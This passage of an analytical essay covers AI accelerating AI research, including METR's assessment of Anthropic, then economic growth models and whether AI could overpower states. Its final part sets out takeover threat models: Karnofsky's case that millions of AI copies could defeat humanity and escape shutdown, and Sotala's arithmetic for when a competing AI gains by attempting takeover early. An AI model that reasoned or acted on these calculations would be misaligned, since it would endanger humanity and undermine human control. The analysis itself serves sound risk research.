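4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point, which is about 60% of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true value may be lower still. But it is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of a point to be rising. A company could be below 15% on average and above it for its latest model.

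### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

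Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The twofold estimate is higher than some specialists had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

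The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

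The result also depends on which models are included. The scores of public models alone could be read as showing that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then carried on as before, though Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. When METR included models from all developers, however, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

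A faster pace doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop, because something other than AI could have caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judges that other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about it. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR they had seen early signs of it doing so.

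Readers can't check much of this, so anyone who accepts the 80% figure is largely trusting METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

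In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

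### Whether AI caused the speedup

A pseudonymous blogger gives a rival explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Scores at the frontier started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That speedup was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no change in pace in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough at the time. The same training method, rather than agents, may explain Anthropic's speedup a year later.

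This would help explain why the speedup shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster period then counts towards the earlier pace. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then, and most of the evidence on that is redacted. Future scores should help, because a new training method would probably produce one jump to a steady new pace, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the pace keep rising.

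If AI really is responsible, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra also works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Effective compute grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI researchers have sped up only the algorithms. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace means growing 12-fold every six months, or 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold a year, and

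ln 36 / ln 3 ≈ 3.3

so algorithms must improve about 3.3 times as fast as before. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling the pace through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that doubling or tripling the pace now takes about ten times as much labour. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at 12 times on average. METR treats these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

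### Experiments need computing power

Cotra's assumption about experiments explains how a tenfold gain for researchers can produce only a doubling in overall progress, and it also makes an intelligence explosion less likely. OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An AI company could run a million AI researchers and still not have enough chips for most of them to run their experiments.

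The simple model shows how much this matters. With a fixed number of chips and equal weights for labour and experiments, doubling the AI workforce makes research only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. At *r* = 1.2 the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much research, so it takes

1.78 / 1.41 ≈ 1.26

times as long as the last. The case that accelerated in the table now slows down, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If labour and computing power can't replace each other at all, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

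How well labour and computing power can substitute for each other is an open question. Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate this from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. METR's findings give some indirect evidence. Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a roughly twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since computing power has not yet stopped the gains. Labour was the scarce input for at least some work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

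Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The number of chips won't stay fixed either. The world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would keep research moving even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. (Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so that growth isn't guaranteed.)

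Computing power may also limit which discoveries are useful. Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. If most progress comes from such algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could invent excellent algorithms but have no training run large enough to benefit from them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year, and that with a fixed number they might look for different ones.

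### Harder ideas and missing data

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping growth steady has taken more and more research. The value of *r* already allows for this, since it measures how much extra research each doubling needs. AI changes the supply of researchers. A chip company can't double its staff each time it doubles the performance of its chips, but an AI developer could do something close to that by running more copies.

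The objection is stronger if *r* falls as the best ideas run out. Some kinds of progress have a hard limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no amount of research can do more than double it. AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose that building a model takes two steps, each needing 50 units of computing, and that AI makes the second step 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to

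50 + 0.5 = 50.5

so the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive while AI was improving the second step and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the first as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result is cheap, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

Data could be another limit. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, and filtering web text seems to be a one-time improvement. But developers now also train models on practice problems with checkable answers, and AI could help design those. Some research suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make data shortages less serious.

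### How long acceleration would have to last

An *r* above 1 produces hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as efficiency grows. Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In finite systems, friction usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, and the curve flattens into an S shape. For AI to keep accelerating, *r* has to stay high enough through every doubling, but ideas that are harder to find, scarce chips and missing data can all lower it. A high *r* today is therefore weak evidence that *r* will still be high after a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

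This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but a short explosion could still matter a lot. If *r* started at 1.5 and fell by 0.1 with each doubling, progress would accelerate for five doublings before *r* reached 1, and efficiency would rise 32-fold. A company that could run 10,000 expert-level AI researchers at the start could then run 320,000 on the same chips. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to pass the threshold, because nobody knows how far below it expert-level AI is. If near-identical copies keep making the same mistakes, more of them may not help much, and the company would need better models as well.

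The sceptics' case therefore depends on how soon the frictions appear. Genewein and colleagues say this is unknown because the automation of AI research has only just begun. After reading METR's report, Davidson became moderately more confident that there will be an explosion, and his confidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research rose more. These claims are separate because AI could replace every researcher at a company and each discovery could still take longer than the last.

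An explosion in AI research might also leave AI short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most economic work needs. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become far better than any company at writing efficient code but remain worse than a good team at negotiating a merger or running a hospital. METR's estimate has the same limitation, because it covers well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how far those gains extend to open-ended work.

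But the gap may not last. An AI system that was superhuman only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. If a model could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, developers would no longer need to prepare training data for each job, and progress in AI research could spread quickly to other kinds of work.

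## How far greater research ability would change the economy

Faster research makes people richer only when someone turns the discoveries into goods and services, and that takes factories, workers and time. Some economists think AI could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%, while others expect very little change. Most of them use similar models, so their forecasts differ mainly because of a few numbers and assumptions.

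### How growth could feed on itself

A country can double its machines much faster than it can double its workforce. In ordinary growth models each extra machine therefore adds less than the last, because there are too few people to use it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what would happen if machines could do every task. Output *Y* would then depend only on capital *K*, which includes buildings, robots and computers:

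*Y* = *A* × *K*

Here *A* is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output, a share *δ* of the capital wears out each year and *A* grows at the rate *g*, output grows at the rate

*g* + *sA* − *δ*

Suppose the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, which makes *A* 0.4. People invest a fifth of output, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and *A* improves by 1% a year. Growth is then

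0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.04

or 4% a year. If *A* doubled, growth would be 12%, and if it doubled again, 28%. But at 1% a year *A* takes 70 years to double. So even full automation of production might raise growth only slightly at first, unless something also made capital more productive.

Research could do that. In another version of the model, AI replaces the researchers too, so extra output buys more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. If existing ideas also make new ones easier to find, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, so the model can hold only for a while, like the one of AI research.

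In practice ideas seem to get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, allow for this. They write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

so that doubling capital multiplies output by 2^*β*. Research spending *I* makes *A* grow at a rate proportional to *I*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*, where a larger *φ* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Doubling research spending for good eventually multiplies *A* by 2^(*λ*/*φ*). Growth accelerates if doubling both kinds of investment more than doubles output, which requires

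*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1

The ratio *λ*/*φ* does the same job for the whole economy as *r* does for AI research. The best estimate for the United States is about 0.32, so research alone would not sustain an acceleration. But if AI workers count as capital, *β* should be close to 1, because twice as many factories with twice as many AI workers should make twice as much. Doubling all investment would then multiply output by

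2^1.32 ≈ 2.5

and growth would accelerate as long as *β* stayed above 0.68. Shortages of land or energy could push it lower.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year without any new ideas. If people saved a fifth of output, each AI that does one person's work could cost no more than about $15,000. That matches the cost at 2023 hardware prices if AI needs as much computing as one estimate gives for the human brain. A higher estimate makes the cost ten times as large, which is far too expensive. However, hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate a tenfold drop would take a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

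The research group Epoch AI built a larger simulation of the same loop. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Output is

*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*

where *F* stands for inputs in fixed supply, such as land, and *T* combines all the tasks that workers do. On tasks that AI can do, AI workers add to human workers. On the rest there are only people, and a shortage there holds back the total.

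Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth took off in the simulation, where it could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. They then made the assumptions harsher, so that AI developers could no longer capture all the benefits of their research, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

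But some of GATE's results are hard to believe. With default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The simulation also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection of less than half that amount, $10.3 trillion, for the whole data centre buildout from 2025 to 2032. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or they may know about obstacles that the model leaves out. One such obstacle, according to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), is that many tasks would need robots, while the model assumes that software alone can replace people at every task. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would speed up growth.

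### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth think that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, doing more of one task is useless without more of the others, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

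At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, the same average that Imas and colleagues used for coders and writers. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and one unit of each. Output is

10 / (10 × 1/1) = 1

Now AI makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited. Their terms drop to zero, which leaves

10 / (1/1) = 10

Output rises tenfold and stops. Better AI for the nine free tasks would add nothing, because the tenth task is now the only limit.

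This assumes that the people who did the nine tasks stay idle. If they all moved to the tenth task and did it as well as the people already doing it, ten times as much of it would get done and output would rise 100-fold, which is the figure Erdil and Besiroglu get. Either way the gain is finite, and whether it looks like an explosion depends on how long it takes.

| Time the change takes | Growth per year if output rises tenfold | Growth per year if it rises 100-fold |
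|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 151% |
| 10 years | 26% | 58% |
| 20 years | 12% | 26% |
| 50 years | 4.7% | 9.6% |

Someone who expects 26% growth and someone who expects under 5% could therefore agree completely about what AI will eventually do.

They could also disagree about the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the gain when tasks that account for a share *s* of total costs become free and nothing else changes:

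(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity. With 90% of costs gone, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the tenfold gain above. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which gives only 2.7-fold, whereas 0.75 would give 1,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti point out that this isn't the same as the elasticity between tasks, because companies also change which tasks they give to machines.

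GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6. If 30% of tasks become free, the formula gives a gain of 73% with an elasticity of 0.6 and 17% with 0.3, so the difference in elasticity accounts for a good part of the gap between the two models.

The formula also implies modest gains from quite impressive technology. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti guess that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third of output. Making all of it free would raise output by half at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than a fifth at 0.3. A 50% gain over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary but still leave growth far below 30% a year.

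However, AI past the threshold would do more than existing office work. The formula holds the remaining tasks fixed, but research can change them. A system that outperformed whole fields of engineering might design robots to rewire old buildings, or buildings that never need rewiring. Greater research ability would then matter mainly by removing weak links.

Jones and Tonetti allow for this in a second model, where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They calibrate it with American history. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then, by their estimate. They run the model forward at two speeds:

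- If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These runs rely on uncertain data about past automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks companies had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

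*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI researchers mainly to weak links, but the expected speed of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they are willing to imagine. Even in Jones and Tonetti's faster run, machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, whereas Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI job to fall fourfold each year.

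However, American growth has stayed near 2% since the early 1970s despite far cheaper computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of that time. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth stayed steady because computers invert matrices at enormous speed but people still decide which matrix to invert. AI that could make those decisions would remove a weak link that faster chips have not removed.

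The economist Daron Acemoglu arrives at a much smaller effect by a shorter route. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expects AI to do about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. With a saving of about 13%, that gives

0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065

or 0.65% in a decade, close to Acemoglu's upper limit of 0.66%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), adds that Acemoglu leaves out gains from better science, since they may take longer than ten years. The estimate may be sensible for weaker AI doing office work, but it has little bearing on AI that outperforms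 research fields.

Many economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists about a world in which AI reached the level of highly competent chief executives by 2030 and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. On average, they gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for US growth in such a world was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. At 3.5%, output takes 67 years to rise tenfold. These economists must expect either very slow adoption or weak links that limit growth much more than in the example with ten tasks. A growth model from the research institute RAND gives an intermediate result, with growth 3.8 percentage points a year higher until 2045 if economies use AI as agents than if they use it only as a tool.

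### How quickly inventions spread

Growth models usually explain little about why adoption takes so long. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, focuses on this question. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications as separate processes, each with its own pace. Invention can be fast, but applications take longer to develop wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed years of driving on real roads to find out what went wrong.

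Adoption can be slowest of all, because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged their buildings and jobs around electric power, decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal" technology, expect it to follow a similar course. They do expect large effects, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. But a tenfold gain spread evenly over 50 years would mean growth of less than 5% a year.

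Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted many of the same limits in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* but expected intelligence to find ways around them. Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. A brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, but can run more experiments in parallel or invent a faster way to measure the results. Amodei therefore predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That is a large speedup, roughly tenfold, but far smaller than one would expect from the number of AI researchers alone.

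Clinical trials are a good test of this disagreement. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit, and that very effective treatments can pass quickly, as the first Covid-19 vaccines did. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is taking longer. Insilico gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Better AI can't make a patient's lungs change faster, though it might find an earlier sign of benefit that regulators would accept.

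However, a long wait doesn't necessarily mean slow growth. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and six to test it. AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the process only from ten years to six. But it might find a hundred drugs at once, and if hospitals could test them all side by side, after six years patients would get a hundred new treatments instead of one. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in investment only slightly reduce the growth they predict for the whole economy. A shortage of trial patients, doctors or laboratory space would be more serious, because it would limit how many drugs could complete testing each year. The case for slow growth therefore depends on scarce capacity, or on delays of decades like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

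### What the economy shows so far

The easiest effect to see comes from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) put the data centre boom into the US Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output, so the boom raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%.

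These numbers are almost no evidence of what AI can do, since building data centres that nobody used would raise GDP in the same way. Furman leaves productivity out of the simulation and calls the signs of productivity improvement "debatable and not large". US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, and which rose by 0.07%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

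In software, much of the gain from AI may be lost between writing code and getting products to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The increase reached 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with agents that work alone. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, and app use didn't increase.

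Demirer and colleagues think that human work later in the process limits output, and they estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Under the square-root formula that Kwa used for Anthropic's engineers, 2.8 times as much coding would produce about 1.7 times as much output. Releases rose only 1.3-fold, so the formula is too optimistic for these developers if coding took about half their time. App use did not rise, which suggests that demand for new software is another limit.

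Employment has changed little overall, though there are some signs of trouble for young people. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, call the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". In August the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total headcount. But Statistics Canada reported that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI may explain part of the drop there.

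### What weaker AI can reveal about the threshold

Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against a later explosion, because growth also starts slowly in some models that end in one. In the slower of their two runs, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last few tasks. Growth eventually explodes under one and falls to a very low rate under another, but for about 75 years the growth figures would be too similar to show which assumption was right. GATE is easier to test, because its default settings would be wrong if AI became able to do 30% of tasks and growth stayed near 3% for years afterwards.

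The slow start follows from the arithmetic of weak links, in which most of the gain comes at the end. Even at the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found in software, the formula gives the following gains as the remaining share of costs shrinks:

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Rise in output at an elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 2.2-fold |
| 99% | 4.6-fold |
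| 99.9% | 10-fold |

Weaker AI falls in the early rows, where large improvements in AI raise output only a little. A system past the threshold would also do the reviewing, planning and managing that slow software development today, so it could move down several rows at once. Extrapolating from current productivity figures would miss that jump.

Present-day data are more useful for finding out which tasks would remain. If robots, construction and clinical trials speed up before AI reaches the threshold, physical work is probably a weaker limit than Jones and Tonetti fear. If only office work speeds up, AI could outperform every research institution and its designs could still take years to build.

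AI could still be harmful even if growth stayed low. Jones points out that production needs every link in the chain to work, but an attacker only has to break one. AI that was superhuman at software and little else might barely raise output, yet help someone hack the financial system.

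## Whether superior capability brings power over states

AI could transform the world without an economic boom by overpowering the institutions that oppose it. AI systems would need the capability to defeat states, and either the systems or the people directing them would need a motive to try. People often argue about both at once, but someone can accept that AI will have the capability and still doubt that it will have the motive.

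### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky considers only capability in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

Earlier writers, including Bostrom, had argued that a vastly more intelligent system could win by inventing better weapons or manipulating people. Karnofsky thinks AI no more capable than a skilled person would be enough. The argument has five steps:

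1. AI can do roughly any intellectual job that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer can run a huge number of copies straight away.
3. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and do research, which makes each copy cheaper to run. Eventually they rival humanity in numbers and resources.
4. Some copies gain control of computers and property that people can't easily shut down.
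5. A population of this size, acting together, gains enough military power to win.

For the second step, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

or about 300 million copies for one year. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky compares the copies to a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

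### The estimate with current figures

Karnofsky's figures describe a system that arrives in about 2036. The largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If each copy took the same compute to run as in Karnofsky's estimate, that would be enough to run only 158,000 copies for a year, 2,000 times fewer than he calculates. Newer models probably used more. A speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest model of 2026, which would be enough for about 410,000 copies.

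But a company can run copies of a model on all its chips, not just the ones that trained it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and developers probably achieve 5% to 30% of that when running models. If each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, OpenAI could have run between 1.7 million and 10 million copies at once.

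The computing power needed to run each copy is a guess based partly on the human brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* avoids that guess by counting tokens. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and a person thinks at roughly 240,000 tokens per working day, which implies about 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 needed more than 240,000 tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, and using the number it needed gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a very wide 90% interval.

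| Basis of the estimate | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run | 317 million for a year |
| Grok 4's training run | 158,000 for a year |
| All of OpenAI's computing, end of 2025 | 1.7 to 10 million at once |
| Tokens produced by GPT-5, 2025 | 7 million at once (400,000 to 300 million) |

The current figures are closer to the size of a large army than to the world's population, and GPT-5 couldn't do everything a remote worker can. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends heavily on growth. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, a company would go from 10 million copies to 5 billion, about the world's working-age population, in roughly four years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is more aggressive, projecting that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its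 computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

The number of chips also matters for the fourth step, because chips are hard to hide. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. On the assumptions above, it could run at most about 4 million copies, so 300 million copies would fill more than 70 such sites. This counts against Karnofsky's suggestion that a huge population of AIs could occupy a fairly small space, perhaps underground. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres with satellite images and building permits, and governments could do the same.

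This objection weakens as AI needs less computing to run. If the computing needed for a fixed AI job falls by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, 300 million copies would fit into a single site of that size after about three years. The copies may not have to hide anyway. Karnofsky expects people to build the hardware and put AI in charge of important work because it is profitable, so by the time anyone noticed a problem, shutting the systems down could be very costly.

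### Why a takeover could come before the threshold

If many human-level systems are enough to defeat humanity, a takeover could happen while AI is still below the threshold. Copies of one model all have the same gaps in ability, so hundreds of millions of them might run a hospital badly and still win a conflict that didn't require that skill. But whether such AI is below the threshold depends partly on what counts as one system, because a population of AIs that could outplan every government would probably outperform many other institutions too, even if no single copy did.

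*Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI or a group of people achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely.

Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI can gain such an advantage with only the abilities that a takeover depends on, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. How good it has to be at them depends on how well people can defend themselves.

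Sotala also defines a weaker "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI with this advantage could do terrible damage and still lose. It might seem irrational for an AI to act before it was likely to win, but competition can change that. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival AI will act first. If it waits, its chance of success is

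0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

so it does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. The first serious attempt could therefore come from a fairly weak system. Some AIs might not want to rule the world at all, and might act only to protect themselves from stronger ones.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls transformative AI "prepotent" if people could neither stop nor reverse the change it brings, even if everyone agreed to. That change must be at least as large as the one humanity has made to the Earth. The definition doesn't require a conflict, and people might still be able to steer such AI.

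Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that could make AI prepotent. The first, outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals, is close to the threshold. The other two don't require AI to outperform research institutions. AI could copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal, or it could persuade nations to hand over control of their resources.

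Critch and Krueger also argue that people would probably not survive an arbitrary prepotent AI, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and complex food, and machines don't. But developers don't choose AI systems at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough for people to survive.

### What the conquistadors show

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three historical examples of small forces defeating large states to argue that a conqueror does not need more power than everyone else combined.

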